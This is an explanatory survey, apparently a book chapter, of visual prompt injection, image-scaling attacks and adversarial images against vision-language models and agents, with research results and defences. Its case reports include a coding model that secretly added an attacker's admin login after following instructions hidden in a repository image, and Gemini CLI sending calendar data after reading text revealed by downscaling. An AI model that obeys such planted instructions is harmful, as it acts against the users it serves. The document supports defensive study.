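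The previous experiment did not use readable writing, and it could not measure actions because the models had no tools. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pictures with ordinary text in the corner. Most detected the text more than 80% of the time and transcribed it fairly accurately. The researchers then used the models as agents that had to turn a user's request into a list of steps, such as selecting an object and replacing it. An image-editing agent based on GPT-4o followed misleading text in only 7.8% of cases. If it read the text in 80% of cases, it followed about one in ten of the instructions it read.

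The chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(reads the text) × P(plans to follow it, having read it) × P(the plan is carried out)

Better reading raises the first factor, and training may lower the second. The third depends mostly on the software around the model, such as whether it asks the user to confirm a payment.

Even Chang and colleagues measured plans rather than completed actions in their main experiment. They counted an attack as successful if the plan became closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's, based on its steps, words and meaning. A plan can meet this standard without matching the attacker's goal exactly.

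Earlier tests often asked a model what a vehicle should do next in a scene that contained a written direction. Following the sign is a reasonable answer to that question. A test can show whether the model obeys the user or the sign only when the user has asked for something else.

### False captions on medical images

In medicine, a changed answer can do harm on its own. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, with three images of each of six kinds, including CT scans, ultrasound and photographs of skin. The researchers asked four models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to report the organ as healthy. They made 594 attacks and measured how often the models missed the tumour.

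| Model | Missed without the instruction | Missed with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The difference between the columns matters more than the second column alone, because these models missed many tumours even without the instruction. Reka Core had the highest miss rate under attack, but the instruction raised GPT-4o's the most, by 67 percentage points.

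The totals combine several ways of delivering the instruction. Clusmann and colleagues put it in the user's text, in the medical image, or in another image shown just before. Putting it in the earlier image did less harm overall. They also tried faint and tiny writing, which a doctor might overlook. Faint writing worked about as well as conspicuous writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it was less effective on the Claude models, where the miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

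Telling the models to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not reliably help the other three models. Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer did not solve the problem either. The second copy saw the same image and could also follow the instruction written in it.

In a later study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 video clips from operations and endoscopies. They asked questions such as whether there was bleeding or whether a needle was visible, and put false text either in the prompt or on the screen. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

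| Model | No attack | False text in the prompt | On screen at the start | On screen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

For every model, text that stayed on the screen was about as harmful as text in the prompt, with a difference of no more than five percentage points. This would be expected if the models do not firmly separate image content from instructions.

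Some of the false text made a claim instead of giving an instruction. In a closer look at bleeding, a caption stated that the software had detected none. Accuracy on ten clips with visible bleeding fell from 100% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 100% to 42% for Qwen. The opposite caption, on ten clips without bleeding, reduced Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Like CLIP with the apple, the models answered according to the label rather than the picture. A safeguard that checks only for commands would miss such a caption.

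The researchers also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. The false caption made these assessments less accurate too, and the researchers conclude that it disrupts perception, not just the final decision. Another possible explanation is that the models adopted the caption's claim first and then produced assessments to fit it. Under attack, reasoning in steps raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

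Both medical studies assume that someone can alter the images before the model receives them. Clusmann and colleagues note that scans often reach a hospital from outside practices on a disc or through a server, and that a malicious browser extension could change what a doctor submits. Someone with this access could also swap two patients' scans, which might fool the doctor too. The added writing leaves the tumour visible, so it does the most damage where nobody checks the model's answer. The studies show that these models were easy to mislead, but they don't show that anyone has attacked a hospital this way. Companies have since replaced most of the models.

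### Agents that read screenshots and code

An attacker can reach an agent much more easily than they can reach a hospital scan, because an agent looks at pages and files written by strangers. A browsing agent may take a screenshot of a page, interpret it and produce a command, such as a click at a certain position. Another program then carries out the command, so a wrong answer can itself be the harmful action.

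In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison discusses a warning from the security team at Brave, a browser maker. The team found that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, and others like it were vulnerable to screenshots containing instructions that users could not see. These browsers often have access to accounts where the user is already signed in. According to Brave, just asking one to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data.

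*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that earlier visual injections were substantially less effective on commercial models that outsiders can use only by submitting requests, particularly at producing harmful behaviour. The researchers then developed a method that made such models output the exact text of a harmful action, even though the user had asked for something harmless. They also found that adding an instruction in an image could make an attack succeed where an instruction in ordinary text had failed alone. Weak results from older attacks are therefore poor evidence that commercial agents are safe.

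Coding assistants can also be attacked this way, since they open the files in a software project, including the images. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a demonstration by academics in the ASSET Research Group. They put instructions in an image and mentioned the image in a text file that tells coding assistants how to work on the project. An assistant then followed the image's instructions during a later task.

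The security company DeepKeep reported a similar attack in July 2026. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, using material from a public code repository. An image in the repository contained hidden instructions, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker, without telling the developer. DeepKeep says that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible, and that some models that refused an instruction in text followed it in an image.

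In both demonstrations the model did what the attacker wanted, an outcome few of the larger experiments measured. But neither account gives a success rate, and DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks. The attacker in DeepKeep's test would also have needed the developer to publish the new code without noticing a login system nobody had asked for.

### Signs that a robot ought to obey

A coding assistant could ignore every instruction it finds in an image with little loss, but a robot should follow many of the written instructions it encounters in the world. When the user's request conflicts with writing in the scene, the agent has no reliable way to decide which to follow. Chang and colleagues call this problem "trust boundary confusion".

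Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign that tells a car to turn right. It may direct traffic around a roadblock, it may belong to a car park unrelated to the trip, or someone may have put it up to send the car over a cliff. Because the words are the same in each case, the researchers classify a sign by the consequences of following it. A sign is helpful if following it keeps the agent's plan within safety rules, even if this means overriding the user. It is misleading if following it breaks those rules or departs from the user's request without good reason.

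An agent should obey some signs, such as a roadblock warning, and ignore others, such as one directing it off a cliff. If a test measured only whether a model obeys harmful writing, a model that ignores all writing would look perfectly secure. Chang and colleagues therefore tested both harmful and helpful writing, in 250 image-editing cases and 100 household robot tasks. The helpful writing included a copyright notice on a picture and a warning that a microwave was out of order.

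The table shows how often the agents followed each kind of writing. The last two columns show the results with a safeguard that the researchers designed.

| Model | Misleading | Helpful | Misleading, with safeguard | Helpful, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
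| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 could read both kinds of writing, but it never followed the misleading writing and ignored more than 96% of the helpful writing. Chang and colleagues conclude that most models are more easily swayed by misleading writing than by helpful writing, especially in the robot tasks. In these figures, every model except Claude was swayed more by helpful writing, so the conclusion presumably rests on the robot results.

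Which failure matters more depends partly on how common planted signs are. Suppose a robot meets 990 real warnings and 10 planted ones. At GPT-4o's rates, it would ignore about 347 real warnings and obey one planted sign. At GPT-5's rates, it would ignore about 953 and obey none. Ignoring real warnings is far more common in both cases, but an attacker can put a planted sign where it will do the most damage, so the counts alone don't show which failure matters more.

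A model that ignores writing may also be less robust than it seems. The GPT-4o editing agent followed 7.8% of misleading instructions at first and 28.7% when they were worded more insistently, but only 4.7% when the wording was more emphatic still. The Qwen agent hardly responded to any wording. But a perturbation calculated from Qwen's weights, with a budget of 16/255, made it adopt the attacker's plan in 94% of cases. The same perturbations worked at most 14% of the time on InternVL3 and almost never on GPT-4o. Other images designed to produce a particular behaviour also transfer poorly between models.

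Chang and colleagues also demonstrated these failures in a few physical or realistic scenes. A robot arm followed a user's request to put a toy rabbit in a box despite a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. It refused another, legitimate request because of an irrelevant phrase on a nearby artwork. In edited street scenes, a driving model turned right because of a billboard and drove past a road-closed sign. Another model, choosing where to land a drone, picked a roof with people on it because a sign there declared it safe. These are single cases without success rates, but they show that the same system can ignore a relevant warning and follow text it should disregard.

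The simplest safeguard, a filter that removes all writing classified as an instruction, stopped every misleading instruction to the GPT-4o agent but also every helpful one. The researchers' safeguard calls the model three times. The first call lists all the writing and symbols in the scene without acting on them. The second compares the list with the user's request and decides whether the writing is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to divert the agent. The third makes the plan. This greatly improved the results for six of the seven models, but three calls may take too long for a moving car.

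The second call also has to judge a sign by its content and surroundings, since the image does not show who put it up. It can recognise that a billboard has no authority over traffic, or that a roof with people on it is a bad place to land. But it would probably accept a convincing "Road closed" sign that a prankster put on an open road, as most human drivers would.

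## How can a person and a model see different things in the same file?

Someone who looks closely at a picture can usually find an instruction written in it, unless the model receives a different version from the one on the screen. In the marketplace example, the system shrinks a photograph of 36 million numbers to 150,528 before the model gets it, and nobody looks at the small version. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker exploits this step by making a file that shows one thing at full size and something else when shrunk.

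### Sampling too sparsely

Shrinking a picture is a form of sampling, which means describing something by fewer values taken at regular intervals. Suppose a row of 512 pixels alternates between black and white, and a program reduces it to 64 by keeping every eighth pixel. Eight is even, so the pixels it keeps are either all black or all white. A person looking at the original from a distance would see grey.

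Engineers call this aliasing. When the samples are too sparse, a fine pattern turns into a different, coarser one. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem gives the condition for avoiding it:

f_s ≥ 2 · f_max

Here f_s is the number of samples in the row, and f_max is the number of times the finest pattern repeats in it. With 64 samples, a row can represent at most 32 repetitions, but the striped row has 256. Aliasing usually happens by accident, as when a finely striped shirt shows wavy bands on television. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) describes image-scaling attacks as "targeted aliasing", because the attacker arranges the fine detail so that the samples form a picture of his choice.

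The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies single pixels at regular intervals and discards the rest. To go from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, it keeps one pixel from each block of 8 by 8:

(64 × 64) / (512 × 512) = 4,096 / 262,144 ≈ 1.6%

Only those 4,096 pixels determine what the model receives. The other 258,048 make up almost everything a person sees, but changing them does not affect the model's answer.

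Other methods calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels inside a small window. Quiring and colleagues give an upper limit for the share r of pixels that count:

r ≤ (σ / β)²

σ is the width of the window in pixels, and β is the factor by which each side of the picture shrinks. The table shows the formula's results for β = 8.

| Method | Window | Largest share of pixels that count |
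|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 × 1 | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 × 2 | 6.3% |
| Bicubic | 4 × 4 | 25% |
| Area | 8 × 8 | 100% |

The bilinear and bicubic methods also give the most weight to the pixels nearest the centre of the window, so an attacker can concentrate on those. The area method averages all the pixels in a block equally. Suppose every pixel in a block of 64 has a brightness of 200, and the attacker sets one of them to 0. If nearest-neighbour scaling keeps that pixel, the model receives a black pixel. The area method gives (63 × 200) / 64, or about 197. To bring the average down to 100, the attacker would have to blacken half the block, and a person would then see a darker block too.

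Antialiasing works on the same principle. A smoothing filter blurs the picture before sampling, so each sample reflects its surroundings and patterns too fine for the smaller picture disappear. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, the imaging library Pillow did this by widening its bilinear and bicubic windows as the picture shrank. Two other popular libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, kept the windows at the fixed sizes in the table.

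### The sheep and the wolf

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave the first full account of the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing*. They altered a picture of a sheep so that it became a wolf when a program shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. A classifier then gave "white wolf" a score of 88.9%. Its five highest scores matched those for the hidden wolf picture to four decimal places.

The classifier correctly identified the picture it received. Unlike a perturbation calculated from a network's gradients, an image-scaling attack takes effect before the network processes the image, so it works on any model behind the same resizer. Making the network more robust would not help, because the network receives an ordinary picture of a wolf.

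Xiao and colleagues also tested four commercial image-recognition services. They collected 935 photographs of things other than sheep and altered each one so that it would become a picture of a sheep when shrunk. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their most confident answer for every picture. Microsoft's Azure, which returns several tags for each picture, gave "sheep" a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the pictures. After the researchers reported the problem, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began working on a fix, and Microsoft acknowledged it.

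None of the four companies had published how it resized pictures, but the researchers inferred this from the services' answers. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues have since recovered preprocessing settings from newer commercial models, including GPT and Claude (*Steal the Patch Size*, 2026). Companies therefore can't rely on keeping these settings secret.

The victim can also be a person. Web browsers shrink pictures to fit a page, and Xiao and colleagues found that the hidden picture could appear there too. They suggest that a fraudster could send two people the same scanned contract and have it display different terms in their browsers, though they had not seen anyone do this.

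The attack works only if the original picture is much larger than the reduced one. Otherwise, there are too few spare pixels to hide the change. Brightness also matters, since a black picture hidden in a white one leaves visible dots.

### A repair that works

Quiring and colleagues showed altered pictures to 36 people and asked what they saw, to test how well the pictures hid their contents. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the original was more than five times as wide as the reduced version. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted the hidden picture, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

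The researchers then designed new attacks against area scaling. These still made the classifier give the chosen answer every time, but the hidden picture was always visible. The attacks had to change about half the pixels in most of the pictures. Choosing an original that already resembled the hidden picture didn't solve the attacker's problem either.

For systems that must keep a vulnerable resizing method, Quiring and colleagues propose taking each pixel that the resizer will use and replacing it with the median of its neighbours. An attacker would have to change about half of those neighbours to control the median. The defence restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of the altered pictures. Attackers who knew about it could defeat it only with changes that people noticed in the vast majority of cases.

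Such success is rare among defences against manipulated images. Quiring and colleagues attribute it to the well-defined structure of scaling, whereas neural networks are complex. A resizer uses ordinary arithmetic, so an engineer can work out exactly which pixels it uses and correct the method, much as Google's engineers could correct the faulty WebP decoder.

Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, measured how much the repair reduces a classifier's accuracy. He resized 1,000 photographs to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and hid in each a second photograph that would appear when the image was reduced to 299 by 299, the input size of the classifier Inception v3. The table shows how often Inception's top answer matched the original photograph and how often it matched the hidden one.

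| Pictures | Visible photograph recognised | Hidden photograph recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, no smoothing | 86.9% | nothing hidden |
| Altered, no smoothing | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Unaltered, with smoothing | 85.0% | nothing hidden |
| Altered, with smoothing | 82.1% | 0.3% |

Without smoothing, Inception recognised the hidden photographs about as well as it normally recognises any photograph, but with smoothing it did no better than chance. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about two percentage points, probably because of the blur, and it can make resizing large pictures take orders of magnitude longer.

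Lohn also gave the altered pictures to VGG16, a classifier that shrinks its input to 224 by 224 pixels. VGG16 never recognised the hidden photographs, but its accuracy on the visible ones fell from 71.3% to 34.3%. A picture hidden for one size does not appear at another, though stray pixels from it can still reduce accuracy. An attacker can also hide a separate picture for each of two sizes. In Lohn's example, a picture of a sloth became a shark at one size and a boat at the other.

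Lohn presents smoothing as a form of input sanitisation, changing or rejecting an input so that it can do no harm. Smoothing requires little more than changing a setting, but OpenCV and TensorFlow left it off by default at the time, so it protected only developers who knew about the problem. A system can also look for the attack instead of neutralising it. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that they could reliably detect attacks that replace the whole reduced picture, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

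### Instructions that appear after shrinking

These early attacks replaced one object with another. A VLM can also read text, so an attacker can use the reduced picture for visual prompt injection, with an instruction that the user doesn't see in the full-size image. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several Google products in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*.

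The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, a tool for working with Google's Gemini model by typing commands. The user gave it a picture that looked harmless. The system shrank the picture, which made an instruction legible, and the model followed it by sending data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the shrunken picture, so the user had no chance to notice the instruction.

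The theft also depended on how the user had connected the model to other software. Trail of Bits used the default configuration for Zapier, a service that links apps, which approved every action without asking the user. If the tool had asked for confirmation, the hidden text would still have reached the model, but the user could have refused to send the data.

Trail of Bits reports that image-scaling attacks also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio, and Genspark, another company's AI product. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the reduced one, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image. The demonstrations show that the weakness was still present in commercial products six years after Xiao and colleagues described it. They don't include success rates, so we can't tell from them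 how reliable the attack was.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to measure this by repeatedly adjusting images based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. They report a success rate of 84.5% in their summary, but 87% and 91% for the two versions of the method in their results section. They used only 20 images and one model, so their figures are weak evidence about other products.

### How far the picture has to shrink

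*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The researchers used an image generator to make 300 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, combining 30 hidden phrases with 10 detailed scenes, such as woven fabric and dense leaves. They asked four commercial models to describe each picture and report any text in it. An attack succeeded if the model missed the phrase at full size but found it after the researchers shrank the picture.

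| Size after shrinking | Pixels compared with the original | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.6% | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 6.3% | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 19.1% | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 43.1% | 5.60% |

At 64 by 64, rates for individual models ranged from 54.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. An existing generator not trained for this purpose averaged 41.1%, so a large part of the effect did not depend on the researchers' method. At 224 by 224 and above, no model exceeded 10.7%.

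Zhao and colleagues describe the smallest size as a stress test, not an estimate of what commercial models use. Image encoders commonly take inputs of 224 or 336 pixels, and the attack rarely worked at those sizes. But every original in the test was 512 pixels wide, so the results don't show whether the attack depends on the final size or on how much the image was shrunk. They leave open whether it would work on a photograph 4,000 pixels wide that a service reduces to 500, which shrinks by about the same factor as these pictures did at 64.

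"Hidden" here means only that a model failed to report the phrase at full size. The researchers don't claim that a person would have missed it.

The researchers also put the pictures on web pages and had two agents use the pages. As with ordinary writing in pictures, the agents noticed the hidden instructions far more often than they acted on them. Gemini 3 Flash reported the instruction in 67.7% of cases, compared with 37.3% in the baseline test, and GPT-4o did so in 30.3%, compared with 12.7%. Gemini took a harmful action in 4.0% of cases, compared with 2.3% in the baseline, and GPT-4o did so in 3.7%, compared with 1.7%. If each rate covers all 300 pictures, that is an increase of five or six harmful actions per agent.

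### Why smoothing did not stop this attack

Zhao and colleagues tested several defences on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, using a separate set of 100 pictures. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 68% of the time. The rate was 67% with area scaling, a median filter or blurring, 69% with JPEG compression followed by area scaling, and 68% with random masking of parts of the picture.

This seems to contradict Quiring and colleagues, who found area scaling effective. The explanation is probably that the newer pictures don't rely on aliasing. Their letters are broad patches of light and dark, which the fine texture of the fabric or leaves makes hard to recognise at full size. Shrinking the picture removes the texture and leaves the patches. Averaging and blurring do the same, so they preserve the message. Quiring and colleagues showed how to make a reduced picture faithful to the original, but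 even a faithful reduction can make text easier to read.

Zhao and colleagues designed a check called ScaleGuard, which has a model read the full-size picture and nine reduced versions, made with three sizes and three scaling methods. ScaleGuard rejects the picture if text that is absent from the full-size reading appears consistently in the readings of the reduced versions.

| Attacker | Pictures tested | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Harmless pictures rejected |
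|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know of the check | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 of 70 |
| Knew of the check | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 40 |

The attacker who knew of the check trained the image generator further on pictures that had got past it. ScaleGuard then rejected 27.5% of the new pictures instead of 40%. But the new pictures also seem to have been less effective to begin with, since they succeeded only 42.5% of the time without any check. The second test covered only 40 of the first test's 70 combinations of phrase and scene, so some of that difference may have another cause.

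The researchers tested ScaleGuard against only one round of adaptation, but a determined attacker could adapt more than once. They also tested too few harmless pictures to establish how often ScaleGuard wrongly rejects them, because a check that wrongly rejects 4% of ordinary pictures would have about a one in twenty chance of rejecting none out of 70. ScaleGuard also needs to read every picture ten times, and the researchers did not measure the delay.

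The success rates depend on how strictly one judges the answers. The main figures count partial recognition of the phrase as success. When the researchers required an exact match, the attack succeeded much less often, 15.7% of the time without the ScaleGuard check and 5.7% with it.

### Different pictures, identical numbers

Resizing can also remove something that a person sees plainly. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) made pairs of visibly different pictures that reach a model as exactly the same numbers. One pair shows three marks in the first picture and two in the second, and another shows a 3 and an 8.

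This can happen when a simple resizer halves a row of pixels by averaging neighbouring pairs. A pair with values of 100 and 100 becomes a single pixel of 100, and so does a pair with values of 120 and 80. Fine stripes of 120 and 80 are visible against a plain background of 100, but they vanish when the picture shrinks.

More generally, a resizer multiplies the original values x by a fixed table of weights K. If a change d satisfies K · d = 0, then

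K · (x + d) = K · x + K · d = K · x

and the reduced picture is the same with or without the change. Such changes always exist when a picture shrinks, because there are more original values than reduced ones. If a row of 512 values becomes a row of 256, the attacker has 512 numbers to choose and only 256 equations to satisfy.

An attacker can't change any pixel value by more than 255, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Cakiroglu and colleagues calculated whether a small enough change exists for 20 combinations of model, picture size and resizing factor, all using bicubic scaling and including settings for CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. They could construct identical pairs for 17 of the 20, all of which shrank the picture by a factor of 2, 3, 4 or 6. The other three had factors of 1.5 or 2.5. At 1.5, their method would require changes of more than five billion.

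They confirmed the calculation on three open models, where all 45 pairs they built produced identical inputs and none of their 147 control attempts did. They could compare the models' raw scores for 18 of the pairs, and the difference was exactly zero.

Area scaling protects against the sheep-and-wolf attack, but it doesn't solve this problem. It makes the reduced picture resemble the original on average, but the stripes of 120 and 80 have the same average as the plain background, so scaling removes the difference between the stripes and the background.

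### Why more thinking cannot help

Suppose someone asks a model whether a picture from such a pair contains three marks. The model answers yes with some probability p. Since the question and the numbers are the same for both pictures, p must also be the same. The model is right with probability p about the picture that has three marks, and with probability 1 − p about the one that has two. Its average accuracy is

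(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

This is no better than tossing a coin. Telling the model to look again, giving it more time to reason or taking a vote over 100 answers may change p, but p changes equally for both pictures, so the average stays at one half. Earlier tests of commercial models found that extra reasoning did not reliably correct misread pictures. In this case, any model is certain to fail, however capable it is, because the information is lost before the model starts.

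The proof applies only if the numbers match exactly and the system never goes back to the original file. If even one number differs, some program could in principle tell the pictures apart. A system that enlarges the right part of the original may also recover the missing detail. Cakiroglu and colleagues gave a model an enlarged view of the centre of the picture, regardless of the question. Its accuracy improved on 13 of 80 pairs, stayed the same on 60 and fell on 7.

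Such pairs are unlikely to arise by accident. None of the 200 ordinary benchmark images the researchers examined had dimensions that would shrink by a whole-number factor. After they resized the images to suit the method, 48 yielded identical pairs, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8. An attacker could choose suitable dimensions from the start. However, the method fails on models that take pictures at their original size. JPEG compression before the pictures reach the model can also make the two inputs differ again.

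## Do criminals and other real attackers use these methods?

People trying to get forbidden pictures past automatic filters often alter them first, and researchers have collected thousands of examples. Most of these alterations are crude, such as added noise, blur, or a sticker over part of the picture. The few investigators who have looked for criminals using perturbations calculated from a network's gradients have not found any.

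### Why bother with gradients?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most research on defences had little connection to real security problems. It sorted attackers by which inputs they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given picture, with a change nobody can detect | None that they found compelling |
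| Content-preserving change | A given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spam advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

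Most defence papers assumed that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly, which is closest to the indistinguishable change. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product where an attacker would have to follow that rule. A fainter change might be easier to deny or take longer to discover, but an attacker who can't make a faint change can use a cruder one. For example, pirates crop the video of a boxing match or film a television screen, and viewers tolerate it because they want to see the fight.

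The attacks usually given as examples also have simpler alternatives. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which works in any light and against any model. Designing stickers to fool the model takes expertise, and such stickers mostly failed against cars on the market. If a driver makes a camera misread his licence plate, a person may then check the photograph, so it would be more effective to make the plate unreadable to people too.

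An attacker may not need to alter anything. If a filter misses a share e of forbidden pictures, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of k ordinary pictures gets through is

1 − (1 − e)^k

If the marketplace filter misses 5% of ivory photographs, a seller who uploads unaltered photographs of 20 different carvings has a 64% chance of getting at least one published. Twenty photographs of the same carving would help less, because the filter would tend to classify them all the same way.

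Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, recorded his disagreement with this part of the argument in the paper itself. In his view, the number of mistakes a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find one, repeat it and use it against other models. A one-step gradient attack finds a mistake on most undefended models almost every time, whereas the seller with ordinary photographs has to be lucky. But crude methods can also be quick. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across handwritten digits and typically needed only six tries to fool a model that Mądry's group had trained to resist small perturbations.

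In *Adversarial attacks that matter* (2021), Carlini asked fellow researchers "Do we have real attacks yet?" and urged them to study systems that people already have reasons to attack, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. Carlini said in a later lecture, *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, that companies built the largest models without the known defences largely because people did not see the attacks as practical.

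In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, and found no incident involving adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, human experts had to sort 9,000 phishing pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

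Their explanation is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems can also be harder to probe than a contest detector. Facebook's spam detection has several layers. The first layers aim to block anyone who sends queries in bulk, and the system may respond too late for an attacker to tell which attempt worked.

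Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, despite their paper's title. In their conference slides, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion, also states that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks. It adds that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that these detectors aren't built to answer outsiders' queries. This argument is weaker for pictures, because anyone can compute gradients on a public encoder such as CLIP and try the resulting image on a commercial model.

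### When an unnoticed change is useful

Zhang and colleagues, whose altered pictures misled commercial models in 2026, concede that adversarial examples have until now been mostly a theoretical curiosity and that simpler tricks often achieve the same ends. But they argue that people now use models in a way that gives attackers a reason to hide their changes to an image. Someone who reads Grok's assessment of a news photograph can usually see the photograph too, so a conspicuous alteration would give the attack away.

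An attacker selling through an online shop may also have to deceive an auditor who inspects the listing later. A faint perturbation would let him deny that he manipulated anything, whereas a sticker over the brand name would give him away.

This is a good reason to hide a change, but it isn't quite the example that Gilmer and colleagues were missing. A shopper doesn't see the original photograph, so the altered one only has to look ordinary, and the seller can start with any photograph he likes. A propagandist could also forge a screenshot of Grok's answer for free. The forgery would be easier to expose, though, because a genuine answer comes from Grok's own account and other users may get the same answer if they ask again.

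Calculated perturbations may also be more reliable than simple edits against content filters, where attackers don't need to hide the change. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tried simple edits on pornographic pictures that moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google had flagged. Three edits that needed no tuning changed between 0.8% and 44% of the "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", depending on the edit and the service. Zhang and colleagues calculated perturbations for 100 pictures, based on ten explicit originals, and two other commercial detectors classified the altered pictures as harmless. The services and pictures differed, so the comparison is rough. If platforms get better at catching simple edits, calculated perturbations could become the easier choice.

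Zhang and colleagues report no such attacks by criminals. They discuss what platforms should do if attacks like theirs "start appearing in the wild".

### What investigators have recorded

The cases below differ in how well anyone has documented them, and some did not involve a vision model at all.

| Method | Who recorded it | Did it deceive a learned vision system? | Crude or calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
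| Altered pictures in illicit advertising | University researchers | Yes, in the researchers' tests | Crude |
| Altered pictures aimed at Google's filters | Google researchers | Attempts recorded, success rate unpublished | Crude |
| Advertisements inside spam images | Security researchers | Unclear | Crude |
| Phishing pages | A security company and researchers | It made a detector unsure | Crude |
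| Covered or coated licence plates | Florida police and legislators | Not shown | Crude |
| Licence plate decal | Car journalists | Apparently, in a demonstration | Aimed at plate-reading software |
| Clothing against face recognition | Its sellers | Not shown in criminal use | Varies |
| Hidden instructions in emails | A security company | No, the instructions were text | Written by hand or generated |

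The best evidence comes from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019). They searched about four million pictures from two Chinese sites that ban pornography, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Weibo. They found 4,353 altered pornographic pictures used as advertisements, mostly for sexual products and services. Nearly half had added noise, about a third were partly covered, and a quarter were rotated. One campaign spread 1,325 pictures through 1,314 accounts, and 1,238 of them were variants of the same image. Another picture showed different content in Firefox and Chrome because it looked different on a white background than on a black one.

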